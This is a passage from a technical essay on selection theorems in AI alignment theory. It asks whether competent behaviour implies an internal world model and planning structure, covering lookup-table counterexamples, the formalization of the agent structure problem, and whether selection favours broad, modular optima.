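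Nayebi compares such regime-tracking variables to emotions, since both could affect behaviour across many tasks and persist over time, though he makes no claim about feelings. The proof doesn't fully support this comparison. It shows that the policy must have information about the regime where it reverses a bet, but that information could be spread over many parts of the system or recomputed each time. A variable that tracks day and night is also closer to a belief than to a mood, because a regime in the theorem changes which prediction is correct, while hunger changes what an animal wants even when all its predictions stay the same.

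The last result is that two systems end up with equivalent memories, meaning that each system's memory state determines the other's. It assumes that both face the same evaluation with regret approaching zero, and that neither memory makes distinctions beyond those the large-margin bets require. It also assumes that whenever two histories differ in these bets, some test calls for opposite answers with large margins. In the coin game with bets on the next flip, this last condition fails for HH and HT because the next flip after HT is a toss-up.

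These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The second forbids extra distinctions, and low regret rules out missing ones. Nayebi connects the result with evidence that artificial networks and brains develop similar representations. But trained networks usually store more than they need, which the second assumption forbids. The theorem also permits any relabelling, so it doesn't predict that the representations will look alike, and it gives limited support to measurements of their similarity.

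### Does the system contain a model?

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query a competent policy could calculate a world model from it, although their title states that general agents contain world models. They say explicitly that the theorem doesn't show whether the system uses the model, for example to plan, or what the system knows in any deeper sense.

A lookup table shows how much these claims differ. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a result. For 50 attempts, k can take 51 values, so the tester has 102,000 either-or questions to ask. A table could list the right button for each question, and another 400 entries could give the action to take in each state to head for each other state. A machine that looked up its answers in this table would be optimal on all these goals, and the tester would recover an accurate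 model from it. Whoever filled in the table would have needed information about the environment, but no part of the machine would estimate a probability or predict a result.

The theorem doesn't limit the system's size, and its proof uses only a small set of simple goals, so a modest table is enough to satisfy the premises the proof uses. Richens and colleagues count the small set of goals as a strength, since it means that training on a few tasks could force a system to learn enough for many others. Nobody could build a table for every goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. A real system that succeeds at all of them would plausibly need a compact way to work out its answers, which may well involve a model.

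The table may still contain the information that a model would, and in that sense the title's claim is correct. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure this kind of information without considering the system's internal form. They consider the earlier theorem's class of goals unnatural and instead study a policy that is optimal for one fixed reward. The policy picks one action in each state, so with 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 95 trillion.

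Harwood and colleagues assume that an observer initially considers all sets of transition probabilities for the environment equally likely. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another policy is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion policies. Learning which one is best therefore rules out all but one part in 95 trillion of the possible environments, which gives the observer 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information. In general, the number of bits is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. It is the same for any reward that isn't constant, and for both short and long time horizons.

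Forty-six bits is also exactly what it takes to write the policy down, if all policies are equally likely. So the result measures how many choices the policy makes, and doesn't depend on how much foresight they require. It does depend on what the observer knows at the start. In a real warehouse, pushing tends to have similar effects on similar doors, and someone who knows this would learn less from each additional choice.

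The observer must also know that the policy is optimal. One of the 95 trillion policies lists the best action in every state of the warehouse, but reading it reveals nothing about the warehouse unless the observer knows that it did best there. Richens and colleagues' procedure has the same requirement, since an observer can infer a probability from a button press only if they know that the robot is competent. The information is in the match between the environment and the policy that survived selection, and selection can create that match without building anything that makes predictions.

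Richens and colleagues argue that a competent network must encode a world model in its activations, because the activations determine its choices. But the tester assembles the model from the answers to many questions, and each answer is a choice between two buttons. While the network answers one question, its activations need to determine only that choice. The rest of the information must be somewhere in the network, but it could remain in the weights. Failing to find a complete model in the activations at any one moment therefore wouldn't refute the theorem.

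The recovered model need not match what the system believes. Richens and colleagues set out to recover the true probabilities, which the policy's choices reflect because the policy is competent. They contrast this with Savage's theorem, which can assign beliefs even to a policy that acts at random. If they assume instead that a policy does well by the standards of its own internal model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this version takes the existence of an internal model as a premise. A system may also have an accurate model but plan so badly that its choices don't reveal it, in which case examining its internal activity might uncover the model.

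### Systems that don't take goals

A thermostat has one target and can't be given a goal such as "either press green or press red". The tester can still watch what it does in different states, but she can't raise k until its choice changes. The same is true of the spam filter and *E. coli*. For systems like these, Harwood and colleagues' result is the nearest equivalent. It requires only a single fixed reward, but the policy must be exactly optimal and must see the full state. It guarantees a fixed amount of information about which actions are best, but not the probabilities needed to simulate the environment.

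Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain why so many of the mental abilities associated with human intelligence arose. Animals pursue several goals, and one that has to solve simple navigation tasks without practice, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, must keep its failures below some limit. They infer that it must therefore learn a world model, which could then support imagination, planning and reasoning about others. Special explanations, such as the demands of social life, would then be unnecessary. The difficulty is that the argument depends on which tasks the animal faces. Natural selection favours animals that find water before they die of thirst, but it doesn't favour those that can judge whether a path will be clear more than three times in ten, unless something they need depends on that number. Goals that take several steps put more pressure on an animal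 than immediate ones, but how much of the environment they cover has to be worked out case by case.

A base language model accepts any text, including a description of a goal, but its training doesn't select it for achieving the goals in its prompts. The result on causal states fits it better, because that result needs only accurate prediction. The model outputs its probabilities directly, so no elaborate questions are needed to get them. But Nayebi's tests concern what will follow if the system takes certain actions, while a model trained on text learns what tends to follow when people *report* taking them. People carry umbrellas when they expect rain, so stories that mention umbrellas are more likely to mention wet streets. A model can predict this without distinguishing the effects of carrying an umbrella from the reasons for carrying one, unless predicting other text requires that distinction.

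Models that companies train further on tasks are closer to goal-conditioned policies, because users give them goals and training rewards them for succeeding. The other assumptions in the theorem of Richens and colleagues are harder to satisfy. It requires a fixed, fully observable environment in which the system can always return to earlier states, but a real workplace changes over time, is only partly observable and allows mistakes that can't be undone. Nayebi's bets against lotteries don't require these conditions, and he suggests using them to test leading AI systems in open-ended settings. The tester would recover probabilities for the questions she asked, provided that the system had low regret on those bets.

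## From behaviour to internal structure

A lookup table of stored actions can pass every test that Richens and colleagues set for a capable policy, so passing does not prove that a system plans. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will reach the goal. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, calls it a pre-formal conjecture because nobody has defined its terms well enough to prove or refute it.

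### How big a table has to be

Suppose a machine receives one of ten symbols at each step, and after ten steps it must press one of two buttons. There are 10¹⁰ possible histories. A table with one row per history could list the button a skilled planner would press, and by looking up the right row the machine would behave exactly like the planner.

If the machine has to press a button after each of 10 steps, the table needs 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁰ = 11,111,111,110 rows. At one bit per row, that is about 1.4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. For 20 steps, the table would need about 14 million terabytes. A planning program can stay the same length however many steps it runs for, so a size limit excludes tables for long tasks but not for short ones.

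Garrabrant did not consider the table a clear counterexample, because perhaps only an agent could have filled it in. His longer version of the conjecture allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to someone's attention. This version is easier to believe but less useful, since people who inspect a trained network want to know what is in it now. Garrabrant also saw that anyone can make the conjecture true by defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. He mostly doubted that any definitions would make it both true and useful.

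Alfred Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, worked out how short a table can be. Suppose it stores N inputs and N outputs, and a particular entry i appears nᵢ times among them. With the best possible code, which gives common entries short codewords, the table takes up

L = Σᵢ nᵢ · log₂(2N/nᵢ) bits.

If all its entries are different, a lookup table needs at least 1,529 bits to cover 100 tests and 21,932 bits to cover 1,000. A 5,000-bit program that answers 1,000 such tests correctly is therefore not a lookup table.

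The bound applies only to tables that store their inputs. The table on the phone can use the history as the row number, so it needs one bit per row, whereas Harwood's formula would require about 36. Readers also objected that tables and calculations lie on a spectrum. A program might, for example, find the last digit of a number by arithmetic and then look up that digit's square in a table with ten rows. Harwood replied that this program does capture something about the function, unlike one that stores every answer. He calls his result a very weak selection theorem. That seems right, because not being a lookup table doesn't distinguish an agent from a thermostat.

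### Wentworth's version of the problem

According to John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), a solution would have to prove that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system grows or selection becomes stronger. Thomas Kwa had offered a $5,000 prize for a solution before the post was published.

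Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part that takes in a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. It doesn't have to list every possible action. A car's navigation system, for example, takes in a destination and returns a route. The destination and the route form a Markov blanket around the search, which means that once we know both, we learn nothing more about the rest of the car from the details of the search. The world model, here the map, needs a similar boundary. It takes in observations such as traffic reports and answers the search process's queries. The boundaries may let through random noise, as when a cosmic ray changes a bit of the map, but not useful information.

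This is a demand for modularity that most existing theorems don't meet. Wentworth gives no credit for behavioural equivalence, which excludes the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem. He also rejects environments without hidden state, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues would not qualify.

Wentworth sets a higher standard for disproofs than for proofs. A disproof would have to show that nothing much like the claim is true in any realistic setting. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, but Wentworth argues that real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. His standard is reasonable for a research problem, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because its defenders can answer each counterexample with a new condition.

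"Robustly" is one such condition, which Kwa's original wording had left out. Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, suggested several counterexamples in the comments. A virus can steer a whole population towards coughing, and a computer can run a script that exploits an unknown flaw in an operating system and takes over thousands of other machines. Neither the virus nor the computer plans anything. Another commenter replied that the steering stops once immune systems adapt and programmers fix the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another way. That answers both examples, but the claim now depends heavily on the condition. One commenter illustrated the condition with a thermostat that keeps a room warm while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it. Anything that can do this must be able to plan, but few selected systems have ever had to overcome such opposition.

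### A planner that never stores its beliefs

Flint's more serious objection concerns the boundary between model and search. Suppose someone has to decide how many minutes before an appointment to leave home. Her two models of the traffic predict journeys of 20 and 40 minutes, and have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 given the evidence. She wants to minimise the expected square of the difference between the time she allows and the time the journey takes. An orderly planner first works out the probabilities, stores them, and then finds that allowing 25 minutes is best.

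Flint's alternative starts with an arbitrary plan, say 60 minutes. It samples some traffic models, checks how well each fits the evidence, and moves the plan a little towards the best plan under each model, giving more weight to models that fit better. Then it discards the models and repeats. The plan settles near 25 minutes, but the computer's memory never contains an overall belief about the traffic. For every agent of this kind whose parts are clearly separated, there is one whose parts are mixed together that eventually reaches the same plan.

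The tangled planner shows that optimal behaviour doesn't require a separate, stored world model. It still has to generate models and compare them with the evidence, so it doesn't show that success is possible without modelling. Flint notes that it generally needs more computation, and he would find it very interesting if someone proved that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

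Flint also gives an example where efficiency leads to the separation. A central computer sends out simple robots every day, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and sends out more like them. This process has no obvious world model. To speed it up, engineers could train a predictor on the robots' video recordings and then search for designs that it expects to do well. The system would then have an explicit model and search, which the engineers added only to save time. He suspects, however, that this is one of many ways to organise information for action.

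### Filtering programs by performance and length

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) describes his team's attempt to express the question mathematically. In each round, the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and acts, and the action changes the environment's state. Altair calls a policy an "agent" only if it has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values.

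The team would run every policy in every environment of some class and keep those that perform well enough and are short enough. If perf(π, t) is the overall performance of policy π by time t, and len(π) is the length of its description, the survivors are

POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

The limit on length is there to remove lookup tables. It must leave room for at least one real agent, or no good policy might survive. Altair then replaces the required performance r with δ, the permitted shortfall from ideal performance, and introduces struct(π), a score from 0 for no agent structure to 1 for a full agent. The hoped-for theorem would provide a function ε such that every survivor satisfies

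struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

with ε shrinking to zero as the test gets longer and stricter. The post writes this limit with δ going to infinity, which must be a slip, because a larger permitted shortfall makes the test easier. The limit that fits the argument has t going to infinity and δ going to zero.

Altair says this is not yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined struct. Even with a good definition, the limit is too demanding. As the test tightens, any program of at most n bits whose shortfall eventually vanishes can survive, so ε can shrink to zero only if all such programs are full agents. Flint's tangled planner is a finite program, and the formalism doesn't penalize computation, so a large enough n would include it, along with an agent that has a useless table attached. If either scores below 1, the theorem fails for that n. The theorem would have to keep n close to the shortest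 possible length or make a claim about most survivors rather than all of them.

Short programs that aren't agents cause the opposite problem, because a limit on length favours them. In a maze without loops, keeping a hand on the left wall always leads to the exit, and that rule is shorter than any planner. Altair therefore wants a diverse class of environments. Mazes with loops can defeat the wall-follower, but a walker with chalk can still solve them by marking each passage she uses and following simple rules about the marks. Her record of the maze is on the floor, outside her. To prove a theorem about what is inside the policy, one would have to show why the class of environments rules out such tricks.

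### Searching in training or on the job

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the source of the argument about safes with different combinations, gives a reason to expect a selected system to do search internally. As Wentworth presents it, the more the best strategy varies in ways the system can detect at the time, the more useful it is for the system to do the search itself.

A delivery driver in a town with 1,000 addresses could memorise the best route for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of addresses. If any one of the town's 3,000 streets might be closed, she would need about 3 billion routes, and with two closures about 4.5 trillion. If she had a map and a method for finding routes, she would only need to cross out the closed streets before searching. The variety of situations and the limit on how much she can store together make search attractive here, while either one alone might not.

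Competition can supply the variety. Edouard Harris suggested in a comment on Wentworth's post that even in a simple environment, competing individuals soon face complexity that comes mostly from each other. He noted that neural networks are usually trained without such competition.

But a system can use information about its environment without searching, like the one that opens safes by reversing the digits of each clue. An argument that selection favours search needs environments in which no easily computed rule turns the available information into a good choice. It also has to account for the time and other resources that searching uses, because a hare that stops to compare escape routes may be caught. Training must also be able to build the search gradually, but a partly built route-finder may be useless. Wentworth's own Gooder Regulator theorem accounts for the benefit of delaying a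 decision until more data arrives, but it does so by restricting the regulator's memory and doesn't model the selection process.

### Broad and robust optima

Most selection theorems describe optimal systems, but Wentworth expects the important future results to be about optima that are broad and robust. An optimum is broad if performance drops only slightly under small changes to the system's parameters, such as a few mutations, and robust if the same holds for small changes to the environment. Evolution and gradient descent are unlikely to reach an excellent design if all the designs near it are terrible. They also select designs based on performance in a limited sample of conditions, so a design that suits only one particular sample will tend not to be selected.

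Breadth matters so much because systems have many parameters. Suppose two designs, each with 100 parameters, perform equally well, but one tolerates changes twice as large in every parameter. The region of good versions around it is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times larger, so a random search will almost always find the broader design first.

Structural theorems will therefore probably cover most survivors rather than all, because some survivors will always be tangled planners or agents with useless attachments. Such a theorem would weight each survivor by how likely selection is to find it.

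The choice of weighting can decide the result. One reply to Flint's script for taking over computers was that very few initial states of a computer contain such a script, so the system must include the programmer who wrote it, and she has a world model. Flint answered that very few arrangements of atoms contain a programmer, and that the script is much simpler than a person. By that count, scripts without programmers are more likely. A theorem about trained networks would need a weighting that reflects how training works.

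Breadth also depends on how we write a design down. In many neural networks, multiplying all the weights into a unit by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but makes the optimum wider in some directions and narrower in others. In biology, changing certain single genes can give a fly legs where its antennae should be, which Wentworth cites as evidence that flies are modular. Charlie Steiner objected that such genes turn small mutations into large changes that are not automatically harmful. That sensitivity may help a species adapt quickly, but it is close to the reverse of a broad optimum.

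### Are modular optima broader?

If selection favours broad optima, and modular designs have broader optima than others, then selection favours modular designs. One of Wentworth's arguments for the second premise is that a module has many internal parameters but affects the rest of the system through only a few quantities. With 100 parameters and three such quantities, there are at least 97 independent directions in which small changes to the module don't affect the rest of the system. This shows that modular systems can have broad optima. But a non-modular system with as many parameters also only has to preserve its final behaviour, and it may have just as many harmless directions. To show that modular systems have broader optima, the argument would need to limit the number of harmless directions in non-modular systems, and it doesn't.

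Another argument uses calculus. Near an optimum with two parameters x and y, measured from their best values, the loss is approximately

½(a·x² + 2c·x·y + b·y²).

Here a and b are the curvatures, which determine how much changing one parameter alone worsens performance, and c is the interaction between the parameters. In a modular system, parameters in different modules interact little. Wentworth measured the width of the optimum by the determinant, ab − c². The determinant is largest when c is zero, so he concluded that the optimum is broadest when the parameters don't interact.

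The conclusion is backwards. The region where the loss is at most ε is an ellipse with area

2πε / √(ab − c²),

so a larger determinant means a smaller region. With both curvatures at 1, raising the interaction from 0 to 0.8 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.36 and makes the region 1.67 times larger. Interaction helps because one parameter can compensate for the other. If x rises by 1 and y falls by 1, the loss is 1 without interaction but only 0.2 with it. The same holds for any number of parameters. By Fischer's inequality, removing the interactions between modules while leaving each module's own curvatures alone can never lower the determinant, so it can never enlarge the region.

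Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpreting neural networks, pointed out the problem in a comment. He wrote that with one parameter, the measure would imply that a sharper curve makes a broader peak, and that his own attempt with a Taylor series gave the opposite of Wentworth's result. Wentworth conceded that he had quite possibly made a sign error. He had been picturing long, narrow peaks as small and round ones as large, and thought he might have held the wrong quantities fixed.

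A further comment proposed repairing the argument with the inverse of the matrix of curvatures and interactions. The diagonal entries of the inverse determine each parameter's range, which is how far it can move within the good region if the other parameter adjusts to compensate. If we hold these ranges fixed instead of the curvatures, interaction does shrink the region:

| Interaction, relative to the curvatures | Area with curvatures fixed | Area with ranges fixed |
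|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.60 |

Wentworth's conclusion follows if tangled and modular designs allow each parameter the same range, but the opposite follows if they have the same curvatures. The argument doesn't show that selection keeps either the ranges or the curvatures equal across designs. When mutations change one gene at a time, the damage from the first mutation depends only on the curvatures, not on the interaction. We would need measurements to tell whether modular optima are broader in practice.

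### Growing modules in simulated evolution

Biologists have studied modularity for much longer, mostly without any interest in agents. They often measure it by dividing a network into groups and comparing the connections inside the groups with what chance would produce:

Q = Σ [ e/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum is over the groups, m is the total number of connections, e is the number inside a group, and d is the number of connection ends in that group. Two triangles joined by one connection have seven connections in total, and if each triangle is a group, Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. If all six points were connected to each other, the same division would give Q = −0.10.

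Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) tested whether a changing environment produces modular networks by evolving small circuits of logic gates through simulated mutation and selection. One goal was to output "yes" if X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W, and the other replaced "and" with "or". Both goals require the same two comparisons, so when the goal switches, a circuit with a separate part for each comparison only has to change how it combines the results. Circuits evolved for one fixed goal were tangled, but when the goal alternated every 20 generations, the circuits became modular and adapted to each switch within a few generations.

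Kashtan and Alon reported a similar result for tiny neural networks that took input from a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. The networks had to recognise certain patterns on the left and right, and the goal again alternated between "and" and "or". The networks reportedly developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs.

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013) found that modules could evolve without a changing goal. They used almost the same retina task with a single fixed goal, but also selected for few connections. After 25,000 generations, Q was typically 0.42, compared with 0.18 when they selected for performance alone. When they then changed "and" to "or" once, the modular networks adapted faster. *Regularization causes modularity causes generalization* emphasises that modular networks adapted faster in both experiments,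 although the experiments differ on what makes modules evolve.

At the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a team that included Bushnaq tried to turn such findings into selection theorems. The team argued that changing goals favour modular networks because these have less to relearn. If a change of goal affects only one module with a tenth of the parameters, the search for a new solution involves a tenth as many dimensions.

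The team then tried to replicate the neural-network half of Kashtan and Alon's study and got non-modular networks, whether or not the goal changed. Varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference. The result doesn't decisively refute the original study, because the team used a simpler method to choose parents and didn't attempt the logic circuits, but a general law of evolution shouldn't depend on such details.

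The failure also exposed a gap in the team's explanation. A non-modular network might need fewer changes than a modular one to switch from "and" to "or", and repeating that switch thousands of times could select for that network. Modules would then help only with new changes. To test this, the team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with shared subtasks and never repeating one.

Defining a modular change was also difficult. The team called a change of goal modular if some pair of networks could solve the old and new goals while differing in only one module. A reader pointed out that large networks often need only a tenth of their parameters for a task. Calling that tenth a module and replacing all of it would make every change modular. Bushnaq accepted the objection. He came to regard connection costs as a real cause of modularity, since a network with few connections has to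 keep the most necessary ones. But he doubted that they were the only cause, and thought large networks might also become modular because adjusting so many interacting parameters together gets too hard.

### Modules in trained networks

The retina networks had fewer than 20 units and were trained by simulated evolution. One reader of the team's work tried the idea on a larger network trained by gradient descent. The input was two handwritten digits side by side. In one version, the target output was their sum, x + y. In the other, it was ax + by, where a and b were random whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every ten passes through the data. Both versions used 100 passes, and the second ended with ten passes on the plain sum.

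The reader then changed one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. In a modular network, much of the activity should depend only on the other digit and so stay the same. The average change, relative to the size of the activity, was about 0.68 after training on the fixed goal and 0.55 after training on the changing one. Changing the goal seems to have had some effect, but there were only about four runs of each kind, and the reader wasn't satisfied with the measure.

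Modularity is hard to measure in neural networks. Q was designed for networks of links, but two strong connections in a neural network can cancel out, leaving no information passing between the parts they join. Measures based on shared information can also mislead, because two parts that never communicate can share a lot of information if both respond to the same input. Researchers who divide trained networks into groups of units have reported some modular structure, but also groups that remain heavily entangled with each other. Nayebi's result on separate blocks of tests can't settle the matter, since it only requires the information for each block to be somewhere in memory.

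Even clear modules would be far from the architecture Garrabrant asked about, since a part that recognises patterns on the left of a retina is neither a goal nor a search process. To connect modules to that architecture, the team at the camp suggested training a system to navigate a simple two-dimensional world while its objective keeps changing and the skills it needs stay the same. If changing goals do produce modules, the objective might end up in its own part, where researchers could find and replace it. The team described this as a vague idea for later.
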